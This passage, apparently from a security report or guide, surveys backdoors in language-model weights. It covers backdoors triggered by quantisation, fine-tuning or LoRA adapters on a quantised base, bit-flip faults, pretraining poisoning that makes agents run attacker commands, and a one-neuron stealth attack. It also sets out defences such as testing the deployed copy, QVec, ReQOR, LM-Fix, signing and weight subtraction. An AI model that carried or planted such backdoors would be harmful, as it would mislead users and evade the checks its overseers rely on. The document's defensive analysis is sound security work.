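| 5 | 99.7% → 17.9% | 1.5% → 21.7% | 0.7% → 84.6% |
| 6 | 100.0% → 19.0% | 1.6% → 25.9% | 0.7% → 80.5% |

Before rounding, the attacked model wrote safer code than the original, so someone choosing between them on a security benchmark would have picked the attacked one. The attack would also have been hard to detect from general ability scores. Rounding to 4 bits or more lowered the insecure-code model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by about one point or less.

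Egashira and colleagues also built models that targeted nine GGUF formats at once, so an attacker does not have to guess which one the user will choose. After rounding, 11.3% to 44.4% of the code these models wrote was free of detected flaws, depending on the format. They refused 21.1% to 31.7% of harmless requests, and named McDonald's in 23.9% to 85.9% of answers. In a further test on four smaller models, the attack aimed to make them comply with harmful requests. The attacked models complied with at most 14.7% of these requests at full precision, and with 75.0% to 93.7% after 4-bit rounding.

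The attacks had mixed results on a different family of quantisers. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of secure code fell from 96.0% to 42.6% under GPTQ and from 88.4% to 13.0% under HQQ. The McDonald's payload appeared in barely 1% of answers under either method.

Dardini and colleagues studied this question of transfer on four models with roughly a billion parameters each. In the two translation models, NLLB-200 and M2M100, the payload swapped friend and foe in military messages translated from English into Ukrainian, so that "enemy" became "ally". At full precision, neither model made any swaps in the test. After rounding to 8 bits, NLLB-200 swapped 56.0% of the terms and M2M100 swapped 83.3%. After rounding to NF4, a 4-bit format, the rates were 82.3% and 85.0%. The other two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, summarised political texts. Rounding moved their summaries to the political right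 by 0.22 to 0.33 on an automatic classifier's scale from 0 to 1.

In the transfer experiment, the attacker prepared the models for 8-bit rounding, but the user chose a different format. NLLB-200 swapped 84.0% of terms at 8 bits, 46.3% under NF4 and 5.1% under two other 4-bit formats. M2M100's rate fell from 86.4% at 8 bits to between 5% and 7% under all three 4-bit formats. The political slant disappeared or nearly disappeared. An unexpected quantiser can therefore disrupt an attack, but it does not protect reliably, because a small change to the attack raised NLLB-200's rate under NF4 to 71.8%.

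These numbers are rough. Each comes from a single run, and NLLB-200's 8-bit rate is 56% in one experiment and 84% in another. The military messages were also generated from templates, which probably made the swap easier to teach.

### Testing the copy that will run

The obvious defence is to quantise the model before testing it. Dardini and colleagues point out that this would have exposed the harmful behaviour in all their experiments. It requires no extra training, and the defender can use the full-precision model as a reference, which is missing in most backdoor cases. The two versions should give broadly the same answers, so the defender can run both on the same prompts and look for differences that go in one direction, such as more refusals or less secure code. The comparison will still miss harmful behaviour that none of the prompts bring out.

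Quantising a model oneself with a trusted tool is also safer than downloading a copy that a stranger has compressed. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, mention attacks that insert the backdoor through a modified quantisation tool, which a defender can avoid by controlling the tool. But this does not protect against a source file prepared in the way described above, because quantising it with an unmodified tool also activates the backdoor. A well-meaning volunteer who compresses such a file and uploads it for others activates the backdoor in the same way.

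Users who quantise a model themselves can add random noise to the weights first. In the example with 100 weights at 0.26, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 pushes about three in ten below 0.25, so they round to 0.2 instead of 0.3. The sum after rounding is then about 27, below the threshold of 28. Egashira and colleagues found that noise restored the original level of code security in both models they tried, but Qwen2.5-3B needed ten times as much as Llama-3.1-8B. At the level Qwen needed, Llama began to lose ability. The researchers could measure when the payload had gone because they knew what it was, but a defender usually can't.

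### Repairing a model before or after rounding

Yang and colleagues replaced random noise with a deliberate correction called QVec. It borrows from task arithmetic, the finding that one can add or remove a skill by adding or subtracting the difference between two versions of a model. Here the difference is the change that rounding makes, δ = Q(W) − W, where Q(W) is the rounded copy of the weights W. QVec moves the weights the opposite way and then rounds again:

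W′ = W − αδ, followed by Q(W′).

In the example, δ is 0.04 for every weight. With α = 0.5, each weight moves from 0.26 to 0.24 and rounds to 0.2. The sum becomes 20, well below both the threshold and the full-precision sum of 26. The gap from the full-precision sum suggests why the correction can damage ordinary behaviour.

On an 18-layer image classifier with 8-bit weights, QVec cut one attack's success rate from 97.5% to 0.5% and reduced accuracy by one percentage point. On Gemma-2B, a small language model, it cut mentions of McDonald's from 80–93% to 0.07% in three formats, but the MMLU score fell from 38.9 to 31.9 in one of them. QVec failed on a harder image task at 4 bits, where Yang and colleagues found no value of α that kept accuracy within 2% of its earlier level. When they allowed a 5% loss, the attack still worked on 10% of triggered images.

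The procedure picks the α that gives the lowest attack success rate, which a defender cannot measure without knowing the payload. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) therefore tested QVec with a fixed α of 0.3 on four language models. No attack succeeded more than 6.2% of the time on average, but MMLU scores fell by 4.9 to 11.4 points.

Their own method, ReQOR, leaves the rounded weights alone and adds a correction to them. For each layer operation it feeds the same input z to the full-precision version f_F and the rounded version f_Q, and records how the outputs differ. Doing this on 50 harmless prompts shows the main directions in which rounding has changed the layer. The repaired layer computes

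f_Q(z) + P[f_F(z) − f_Q(z)],

where P keeps only the part of the difference that lies along those directions. The correction can be stored as a small adapter, so the full-precision model is not needed afterwards. Building it takes no training and no examples of the attack.

Seo and colleagues tested ReQOR against three attacks, each with three payloads, on models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Without a defence, the attacks' success rates, averaged across formats, ranged from 11% to 100%. The full version of ReQOR reduced most of them to below 4%, although one remained at 11.3%. MMLU scores were 0.9 to 3.2 points higher than in the undefended rounded models. The full correction increased the average model's memory use from 2.81 to 4.90 GiB. A version limited to 32 directions per layer operation needed only 2.90 GiB and worked nearly as well in most cases.

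The gap between the methods was much wider on an attack that plants a few very large weights. These weights widen the grid step, so many ordinary weights round to zero. QVec can do little to prevent this. For example, with a grid step of 0.1, a weight of 0.02 has δ = −0.02, so the correction raises it to 0.026, which still rounds to zero. The attack succeeded 68.2% of the time with no defence and 65.6% with QVec. Full ReQOR reduced the success rate to 0.3%, and the smaller version reduced it to 6.9%.

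ReQOR relies on the full-precision model being sound. If that model has an ordinary backdoor, the correction may help preserve it. Seo and colleagues also did not test ReQOR against an attacker who knows about the defence and designs the weights so that harmless prompts hardly reveal the change. For now it makes sense to use ReQOR as an extra precaution, in addition to testing the copy.

### Backdoors activated by fine-tuning

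Fine-tuning can also serve as a trigger, although it is harder for an adversary to predict than rounding because the adversary does not know the user's data. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) mentions an attack by Gloaguen and co-authors in which a full model appears harmless until somebody fine-tunes it.

The adversary needs weights θ that behave well and a likely change Δ such that θ + Δ behaves badly. Suppose a harmful output appears when some internal score is above zero, and the score is −1 at θ. If fine-tuning on ordinary instructions tends to raise the score by about 2, many users will trigger the output with harmless data. The adversary can fine-tune on other datasets in advance to find changes that most fine-tuning runs share.

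The defence is to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning and after every later round of training. Trial fine-tuning before adopting the model also helps, but a model that passes after training on one dataset may fail after training on another.

Harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning may not be the result of an attack. Earlier work cited by Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training even when no attacker is involved. To check whether the data are the cause, a defender can fine-tune a trusted model of similar size on the same data. If only the suspect model starts to insert advertisements, for example, the data are probably not the cause.

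Nor does fine-tuning reliably clear out a quantisation backdoor. Seo and colleagues describe one, Q-Misalign, whose effect survives further adaptation of the model.

### Disguised adapters

An adapter makes the adversary's job easier in one respect, because the user may have good reason to trust the base model. The usual kind, LoRA, leaves the base weights W unchanged and adds a compact update ΔW. A tester working at full precision examines W + ΔW. If the user then compresses W to Q(W) to save memory, the system that runs is Q(W) + ΔW.

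The difference between the quantised and original weights, Q(W) − W, is the rounding error. Because the base model is public, the adversary can calculate this error in advance for all the common quantisers. The error slightly shifts the signals passed between layers, and Li and colleagues trained adapters to respond to that shift. The adversary changes neither the base model nor the quantiser, and does not need to know which settings the user will choose.

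They built three such adapters from published ones that do useful work. The first screens content for safety and was meant to approve requests about a banned subject. The second labels the sentiment of financial news and was meant to label negative items neutral. The third chooses which software function to call and was meant to replace one particular function with another. The table gives the share of targeted inputs that produced the adversary's answer, with ranges across five 4-bit quantisers.

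| Task and base model | Attacked adapter, full precision | Attacked adapter, base quantised | Clean adapter, base quantised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 7.3% | 47.7–94.0% | 6.7–10.0% |
| Financial mood, Mistral-7B | 1.3% | 94.3–100% | 0–4.3% |
| Function choice, Qwen3-4B | 0% | 88.0–97.6% | 0% |

The adapters also worked, though less consistently, with settings not used in their training, where success rates ranged from 24.7% to 99.7%. Success rates were 40% to 78% with 4-bit quantisation software from other developers, but only 12% to 16% with an 8-bit method. Folding the adapter into the base model before quantising weakened the attack, but average success rates for the three tasks were still between 43% and 63%. Simple statistics on the adapter's weights showed almost no sign of the attack. The overall size of the update was 14.85 in the attacked safety adapter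 and 14.82 in the clean one.

The matching defence is a paired audit. The defender collects questions with known answers, sorts them into groups, and runs the adapter on both the full-precision and the quantised base. The defender rejects the combination if, in any group, the share of answers that are right at full precision but wrong after quantisation exceeds a chosen tolerance. With 60 questions per group, the audit rejected the attacked adapters 99% to 100% of the time and clean ones 0% to 4% of the time.

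For each task, Li and colleagues drew 100 batches of questions but audited only one clean adapter. The false-positive rate therefore reflects variation between batches, not between honest adapters. The tolerance was 12.5% for content safety and 50% for the other two tasks, so an attack that affected only a tenth of the inputs in a group would pass at either level. A defender who cares about a particular narrow case should give it its own group.

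After a failed audit, the best repair was to train the adapter briefly on the quantised base, using up to 256 trusted examples. Average attack success fell from 75.3% to 5.9% for content safety, from 98.5% to 0.5% for financial sentiment, and from 94.4% to 0% for function choice. Halving the adapter's strength worked well on two tasks, but on the financial task it left attack success at 29.7% and badly damaged normal performance. Deleting the smallest 30% of the adapter's weights hardly helped.

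### What one flipped bit does

A memory fault changes the weights after the model has loaded. The file on disk stays as it was, and its hash still matches.

How much damage a flipped bit does depends on its position. The standard 32-bit format stores a number as a sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and its value is

± 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m/2²³),

where e is the exponent and m the fraction, both read as whole numbers. For 0.5, e is 126 and m is 0. In binary, 126 is 01111110. Flipping the top bit gives 11111110, which is 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

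| Bit flipped in 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.50000006 |

Any floating-point weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 in its top exponent bit, and nearly all weights in a typical network are in that range. Flipping that single bit to 1 can make the weight so large that it outweighs everything else the layer computes. Weights stored as 8-bit integers are less vulnerable, because no bit flip can take them outside the range from −128 to 127.

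In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) caused real bit flips in a graphics card's memory by running a program on the same card as the victim's. They attacked five image classifiers with 16-bit weights, trying up to 50 positions for each flip and reporting the worst outcome. One flip in a top exponent bit reduced a 50-layer network's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.02%, and all five networks fell to 0.12% or less. Flips in the fraction bits lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

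Such an attack is easy to notice because the model stops working. Error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits and uses them to repair single flips, should in principle stop it. Lin and colleagues ran the attack with this feature off, so they did not test that, but they say it uses 6.5% of the card's memory and slows machine-learning tasks by 3% to 10%. Some cards leave the feature off by default, so it is worth checking whether it is on. Even then, several flips close together can defeat the correction.

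### Targeted faults

A less noticeable attack changes a few answers while the model otherwise still works. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, searched for small sets of bit flips that would make a language model give false answers when asked who was the first president of the United States and which mountain is the highest. At each step, their program found flips that made the false answer more likely and chose the one that did the least harm on unrelated text.

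The attack took 3 or 4 bit flips on Qwen3-8B, 7 on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and 13 or 14 on Llama-3.1-8B. Afterwards, Qwen3-8B wrongly named William Henry Harrison as the first US president and Mount Chimborazo as the highest mountain, but it still scored 81% to 85% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Earlier attacks had needed only one or two flips to ruin the same models entirely.

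The side effects were probably not negligible. In 8-bit form, the altered Qwen3-8B scored 48% on a trivia test, while the same model scored 68% after 50 flips by PrisonBreak, an older attack that makes models comply with harmful requests. False answers also took fewer flips when they were already plausible to the model. Replacing the false answers Harrison and Chimborazo with the invented "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon" raised the number of flips from 4 to 32 and lowered the mathematics score from 81% to 60%.

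The attacker needs full knowledge of the weights and access to the machine where the model runs. A targeted attack must also flip particular bits in particular weights, whereas an attack on accuracy can use the top exponent bit of a great many weights. Attackers can flip only some of the bits in memory. Lin and colleagues found only eight they could flip in the part of the graphics memory they examined, while Guo and colleagues found about 5.5 million in the desktop memory they used. The threat of a targeted fault therefore depends heavily on the hardware, and the *TFL* experiments do not show that the attack works on a graphics card.

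### Checking integrity while the model runs

A fault can occur at any time, so checking the model only when it loads is not enough. In *LM-Fix*, Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025) propose a test that can run after every prompt, before the user sees the answer. The system feeds the model a fixed passage and compares the output of its last layer with a stored reference. The two should match exactly, so any difference means that something in the computation has changed.

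Single random bits were flipped 500,000 times in each of ten models. With a test passage of one token, the check caught fewer than half of the flips. With 200 tokens, it caught between 91.1% and 99.8%, depending on the model, and slowed generation by 1.0% to 7.7%. With 1,000 tokens, it caught at least 96.8% and slowed generation by up to 28.9%.

Several flips are easier to detect than one. If each of three flips had an independent 8.9% chance of going undetected, all three would go undetected less than once in a thousand times. Tahmasivand and colleagues also tried versions of PrisonBreak with 5 to 25 flips on a 3-billion-parameter model, and the check detected every one. They did not test it on the targeted flips of *TFL*, which came later. Those flips have to change the model's output noticeably to work, so the check would probably detect most of them.

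The flips it missed were mostly in the lowest bits, and Tahmasivand and colleagues call them safe because the model's average ability to predict text did not change. That is reasonable for random faults, but an average over ordinary text is weaker evidence of safety when somebody chose the flips to affect one question.

When the check fails, LM-Fix finds the damaged layer by comparing each layer's output with that layer's reference. It then solves a set of linear equations to recover the original weights. This requires extra stored data equal to 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory and is more than 100 times as fast as reloading the model.

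The defender has to take the reference from the copy that will run, after any quantisation and with its adapter attached, and should record it only once that copy has passed its tests. If the copy already has a backdoor, the check won't reveal it, because the check only detects changes from the reference.

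## Tracing who could have changed the weights

The checks worth running on a checkpoint depend on who could have tampered with it. Verifying the original developer's signature, for example, can show whether someone else altered the file afterwards, but not whether the developer planted a backdoor. Anyone assessing the checkpoint should therefore start by listing everyone who chose the weights or could have changed them before the model runs.

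| Who | What they can change | Evidence that remains | Check that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of training data | The data, and through them the weights | The dataset, if the trainer kept it | Audit the data |
| Original trainer | Everything | Training records, if the trainer shares them | Verify the training run; test and inspect the model |
| Insider with write access | The stored weights | Access logs; hashes of earlier checkpoints | Compare with a checkpoint the insider could not alter |
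| Uploader to a public hub | Every file in the copy, and its name | The original publisher's hashes and signature | Match the hashes; verify the signature and the signer's name |
| Supplier of a fine-tune or compressed copy | All the weights, with a legitimate reason to change them | The base model | Subtract the base, or repeat the supplier's work |
| Host | The copy that runs, at any time | Outputs, and whatever the host discloses | Compare outputs with a trusted copy, or run the model oneself |

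An honest trainer can still release a compromised model. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this by training language models from scratch. Poisoned text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data (the text used in the first stage of training). Further training on clean data then turned the models into agents that work at a command line. The largest, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command on about 92% of inputs that contained the trigger. The attack still worked some of the time when poisoned text made up only one part in 200,000 of the pretraining data.

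Microsoft has warned that an outsider could also gain write access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Companies therefore need to check models they trained themselves too. Banerjee, a writer on AI policy, describes a hypothetical case in which spies steal engineers' credentials from an AI company because its coding model writes software for much of the economy.

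The host is hard to guard against because it can swap the weights after testing, or give a tester the unaltered copy and a chosen customer the altered one. A runtime integrity check such as LM-Fix does not solve this problem, because a dishonest host could falsely report that the check passed.

### PoisonGPT, and whether real attacks have happened

In the best-known demonstration, *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin altered GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. They changed a single fact using ROME, a model-editing method similar to the one behind *BadEdit*. According to the AI Incident Database, the edited model answered Yuri Gagarin when asked who first landed on the moon. Huynh and Hardouin uploaded it to Hugging Face, the main public hub for models, under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

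The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, was within 0.1% of the original's. ToxiGen does not test knowledge of the moon landing, so this result shows only that a hub could not rely on a general benchmark to catch the edit. A history quiz might have caught it. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Huynh and Hardouin said publicly that the model was malicious.

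Anyone who compared the file's hash with the hash of EleutherAI's own release would have seen that they differed. Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under its real name, so the attack depended on users misreading the name.

Malicious weights can do more harm in coding agents, which run commands as well as answering questions. In *Trained to betray* (November 2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft described how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can trigger remote code execution, in which the attacker's code runs on the victim's machine. They focused on attacks on post-training, the later stages that turn a general language model into a useful assistant or agent. Many developers use other people's datasets and checkpoints for this work.

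No malicious use of backdoored weights outside research has been confirmed. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft has not observed attackers using Lazarus, but Lazarus is only one technique, and the report appeared a day after Microsoft's security team wrote about it. Victims of a well-made backdoor would have little to notice. The lack of confirmed cases is a reason not to exaggerate the threat, but it is weak evidence that any particular file from an unknown source is safe.

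### Hashes and signatures

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash as a given one, so a match means the two files are identical.

A hash is only as reliable as the place it came from. If the file and its hash are on the same web page, an attacker who can replace one can probably replace the other. A digital signature deals with this by tying the hash to a key that the attacker does not have. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for models, which works as follows:

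1. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the release, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. The publisher lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.
4. The user recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, verifies the signature, and confirms that the signer is the expected one.

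Signing the whole list also prevents an attacker from combining genuine files from different releases. The last part of step 4 is easy to skip, but it matters because "EleuterAI" could have signed its own files, and the signature would have been valid for that name.

*Lazare, veni foras* states that provenance shows who signed an artifact and whether it has changed, but not whether it is safe. A trainer who plants a backdoor can sign the result, and so can a thief who controls the publishing process. According to *AI Security Incident Case*, by the security company NSFOCUS, attackers hijacked publishing credentials in June 2026 and released malicious versions of 32 software packages with valid provenance signatures. The packages were not model weights, but the same attack would work against a model publisher.

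Some publishers sign only part of a release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that leaves the signed weights unchanged but alters the templates that turn a user's message into the model's input. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs prevents this attack. Malware scanners look for malicious code in a model file, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes from harmful behaviour that the model has learned. A file with a backdoor in its weights can therefore pass a malware scan.

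A signature on a model protects users only if someone checks it, and checking has spread more slowly than signing. NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue with the OMS format. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that users still had to check signatures on downloaded models by hand, unless they used one of a few tools, such as one distributed by Red Hat.

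### Bills of materials

A signed manifest lists the files in a release, while a model bill of materials lists what went into making them: the base model, the datasets, the software and the later stages of training. For a fine-tuned model, it might give the hash of the base checkpoint, the hash of each dataset and the version of the training program. A judge can use this record to trace each component to its supplier and add that supplier to the list of people who could have changed the weights.

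Each entry is only the supplier's statement until somebody checks it. A dataset is fairly easy to check if the judge can obtain it. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from the standards group C2PA, recommends storing the dataset's hash in a signed record so that later poisoning can be detected, but the hash does not reveal poison already present when the supplier computed it.

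It is much harder to show that the listed data produced the listed weights. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that current methods cannot efficiently bind statements about training data to the resulting model. A supplier could train on poisoned data, list a clean dataset and sign both the weights and the false record.

### Subtracting the declared base

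When a supplier says that a checkpoint is a fine-tuned version of a public model, the judge can download the public model and subtract its weights from the checkpoint's. Both *Lazare, veni foras* and Microsoft's threat intelligence team recommend this, on the grounds that legitimate fine-tuning changes weights across the model, while implanting a backdoor in a few neurons changes a few weight vectors by a lot.

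In this example, a layer has four neurons, each with three incoming weights. Copy A has been fine-tuned, and somebody has rewritten neuron 3 in copy B. For neuron 1 in copy A, the length of the change is √(0.02² + 0.02² + 0.01²) = 0.03.

| Neuron | Base weights | Copy A | Length of change | Copy B | Length of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.20, −0.30) | (0.52, 0.18, −0.29) | 0.03 | (0.50, 0.20, −0.30) | 0 |
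| 2 | (−0.10, 0.40, 0.60) | (−0.09, 0.42, 0.58) | 0.03 | (−0.10, 0.40, 0.60) | 0 |
| 3 | (0.02, −0.01, 0.01) | (0.00, 0.00, 0.03) | 0.03 | (0.06, −0.05, 0.03) | 0.06 |
| 4 | (0.30, −0.70, 0.10) | (0.32, −0.69, 0.08) | 0.03 | (0.30, −0.70, 0.10) | 0 |
| Whole layer | | | 0.06 | | 0.06 |

The total change to the layer is the same in both copies, but in copy A it is spread evenly across the neurons and in copy B it is all in neuron 3. The change per neuron shows this difference, which a single figure for the whole layer would miss.

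The contrast grows with the width of the layer. If fine-tuning spread a change with the same norm as Lazarus's seven-neuron edit evenly over a layer of 12,000 neurons, each neuron would move about a fortieth as far as each of the seven. If the attacker also fine-tuned the whole model to disguise the edit, those seven neurons would probably still stand out unless the fine-tuning changed the weights much more than the edit did.

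Honest changes can also look concentrated. A developer may train only one layer, or add a few special tokens, which can greatly change a handful of vectors. Merging a LoRA adapter into the base model leaves a low-rank change, as *BadEdit* does. A judge can estimate what is normal by running the same subtraction on several trusted fine-tunes of the same base. A neuron that stands out from that baseline is a reason to look more closely, and possibly to restore its original weights and see what changes.

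It is still unknown how often this comparison would miss an edit or raise a false alarm. The main detection experiments in *Lazare, veni foras* tested methods that need no reference model. But Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers behind Lazarus, as saying that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights. That is plausible for an edit as concentrated as Lazarus's.

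### When the comparison fails

Comparing a checkpoint with its base model requires a base that the judge has reason to trust. Many checkpoints have none, because the developer trained the model from scratch or never released the version before fine-tuning. If the supplier names the wrong base, the weights will differ greatly throughout the network, so this is a poor way to cheat. The weights will also differ throughout if the supplier has reordered the neurons, which doesn't change the network's function. A judge who finds reordered neurons should ask why, because ordinary fine-tuning does not reorder them.

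If the original trainer was dishonest, the backdoor is already in the base model, so subtracting the base weights cancels it out. A perfect match with the official release then shows only that the judge has the same backdoor as the release. Subtraction would also miss the backdoors in Zhang's poisoned models, although their trainer could be innocent.

A tampered fine-tune is harder to judge because its changes can be as broad as a legitimate one's. Garg and colleagues spread their backdoor through the whole network in small steps, and fine-tuning on poisoned examples has a similar effect. Copy A in the table could contain such a backdoor, and the column of lengths would look the same. Subtracting the weights still shows which ones changed and by how much, but not what the supplier trained the model to do.

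### Repeating the work

A judge who has the supplier's inputs can try to repeat the work and see whether the same file comes out. Ordinary software can be checked this way on a large scale. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, come out identical when somebody builds them twice.

They tried the same with quantisation, which is far simpler than training. Quantisation matters for signatures because a developer usually signs the full-precision weights, while many users run a compressed copy that somebody else made. That person can sign the copy, but their signature doesn't show that it came from the signed original.

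Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF model repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. None of the 198 that contained usable files recorded enough information for another person to rebuild the file exactly. The main gap was the build environment (the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings), for which GGUF has no field. The source material was available in 148 repositories.

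They then tried to rebuild files from four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the standard 4-bit files. The two missing details that mattered most were the exact recipe for each part of the model and a compiler setting that controls rounding when the processor multiplies and adds. When they supplied both, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. Fixing the compiler setting made the output identical on all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality. An exact check is therefore feasible for compressed files if publishers record what they did.

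If rebuilding gives slightly different files on different machines, whoever compares them has to allow some differences, and an attacker can hide tampering among them. In Liu and Tsai's tests, randomly placed tampering could affect up to about 0.2% of the weights without standing out from harmless variation. That is nearly ten times the largest share that the AI agents in *TrojanMaxxing* changed. Large changes to individual weights are easier to spot, but a targeted edit to the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens, also escaped the statistical test. An exact match also doesn't protect against a full-precision file designed to become harmful after rounding.

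Training is much harder to repeat. The trainer would have to keep the data, the code, the random choices and a series of checkpoints. A verifier could then restart from one checkpoint, repeat the steps to the next and compare the results. Repeating the whole run takes roughly as much compute as the original training, which is practical for many fine-tunes but not for a large base model.

Spot checks take less computation than repeating the whole run, but they are more likely to miss an alteration. If a run has 10,000 segments and the attacker altered the weights in one of them, repeating 100 segments at random has a 1% chance of finding the alteration. A 95% chance would require repeating 9,500. A verifier should always include the last segment, because an edit to the finished file would show up there. This would not necessarily catch an edit made halfway through, which could survive the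 rest of the training.

Huynh and Hardouin argued in 2023 that randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to reproduce published weights, even when the whole process is open. Their claim deserves some caution because they were promoting their own company's alternative, but reproducing weights is indeed difficult. If a verifier accepts small differences, an attacker can also make deliberate changes within that tolerance, and these can have a much larger effect than random changes of the same size.

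Secure hardware can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Such a statement could tie the weights to a dataset and training code without anyone repeating the training run, but anyone relying on it has to trust the hardware and the way it measures the program.

Either method could expose an edit made after training or a supplier who lied about the data, but neither shows that the data were clean. A verifier could reproduce one of Zhang's training runs exactly and get the same backdoor, so verifiers still have to examine what went into a run.

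## What behavioural tests and simulations can show

Records of a checkpoint's origin often leave doubts, so the next step is to run the model on test inputs and check its outputs. Simple statistics show how much evidence a test provides when it finds no harmful behaviour.

### How much a clean result establishes

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs from some source, such as customers' questions. The chance that it passes M tests taken independently from that source is (1 − p)^M. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

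(1 − p)^M = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/M,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 10,000 passes the bound is 0.03%. If the true failure rate were higher than that, 10,000 tests would come out clean less than one time in twenty. The figure of one in 700 for Lazarus, after more than 2,000 clean cases, comes from the same formula.

A failure rate of 0.03% may still be too high for a busy system. A model that answers a million questions a day could fail 300 times a day and stay within the bound.

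The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, which they often aren't. If the 10,000 prompts come from 100 templates, each filled with 100 different names, they may reveal little more than 100 prompts would, and the bound rises from 0.03% towards 3%. The formula also assumes that the grader recognises every failure. An automatic grader that misses half of them doubles the bound from 0.03% to 0.06%.

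By the same arithmetic, if a fraction q of test inputs contain the trigger, testers need about 3/q tests for a 95% chance of encountering it.

| Trigger turns up once in | Tests for a 95% chance | Time at 1,000 tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 inputs | 3,000 | 3 seconds |
| 1 million inputs | 3 million | 50 minutes |
| 1 billion inputs | 3 billion | 35 days |
| 10²⁰ inputs | 3 × 10²⁰ | about 10 billion years |

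The case in the last row is less unusual than it looks. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁴ = 10²⁰ sequences of four tokens, so a tester trying random sequences would have a 1 in 10²⁰ chance on each try of hitting a particular four-token trigger. Testing with ordinary text would soon reveal a trigger that was a common phrase, but an attacker has no reason to choose one.

### Why the bound does not hold against an adversary

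The failure rate p is an average over the source of the test inputs, but an attacker who knows the trigger does not draw inputs from that source. The attack success rate is what matters for the attacker, and it can be 99% even when the model's failure rate on customers' questions is far below 0.03%.

A clean result also gives little evidence about whether a backdoor exists. Suppose an evaluator believes that one checkpoint in a thousand has a backdoor with a random four-token trigger, and tests a checkpoint on 10,000 random sequences. A model that never fails would pass every test, but a backdoored model would also pass them all with probability 1 − 10⁻¹⁶, so the evaluator should still put the chance of a backdoor at one in a thousand. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) makes the general point that when an event's probability is much smaller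 than one divided by the number of samples, the count is almost always zero, so the count can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

Tests are still worth running because they catch ordinary faults and carelessly made backdoors, such as the one in the stop-sign example, which a bright corner pixel sets off. But passing them is very weak evidence that a network has no backdoor with a deliberately rare trigger.

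### Keeping the tests secret

A secret test set may not detect an attacker's change to a network, even though the attacker can't tune the network to pass tests they haven't seen. Tyukin, Higham and Gorban (2020) showed this in *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, and they call such an undetected change a stealth attack.

Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021), in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, set out the problem as follows. An early part of the network, Φ, turns an input u into a list of n internal features, and a later part, F, turns those features into a score. The owner has a secret set V of at most M inputs, with the outputs that the original network gave for them. The attacker knows M but not what is in V. The attacker replaces F with an altered version F_a and picks a trigger u′. The attack succeeds if

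|F(Φ(u)) − F_a(Φ(u))| ≤ ε for every u in V, and

|F(Φ(u′)) − F_a(Φ(u′))| ≥ Δ.

Here ε, which can be zero, is the largest change the owner would overlook, and Δ is the change the attacker wants on the trigger. Unlike most people who download a checkpoint, this owner has reference outputs from the unaltered network to compare against.

One added neuron is enough. Let x be the features of any input and x′ the features of the trigger. The neuron adds

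D · ReLU(κ⟨x, x′⟩ − b), with b = κ(1 + γ)‖x′‖²/2,

to the score, where γ is a number below 1, and κ and D set the strength. The neuron in effect draws a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the trigger and responds only to inputs beyond it. If x′ has length 1 and γ is 0.9, the boundary lies at ⟨x, x′⟩ = 0.95. The trigger itself scores 1, which is 0.05 past the boundary, and κD = 1,000 turns that into a change of 50. An input that scores less than 0.95 gets exactly zero from the neuron, so the network's output on it does not change at all.

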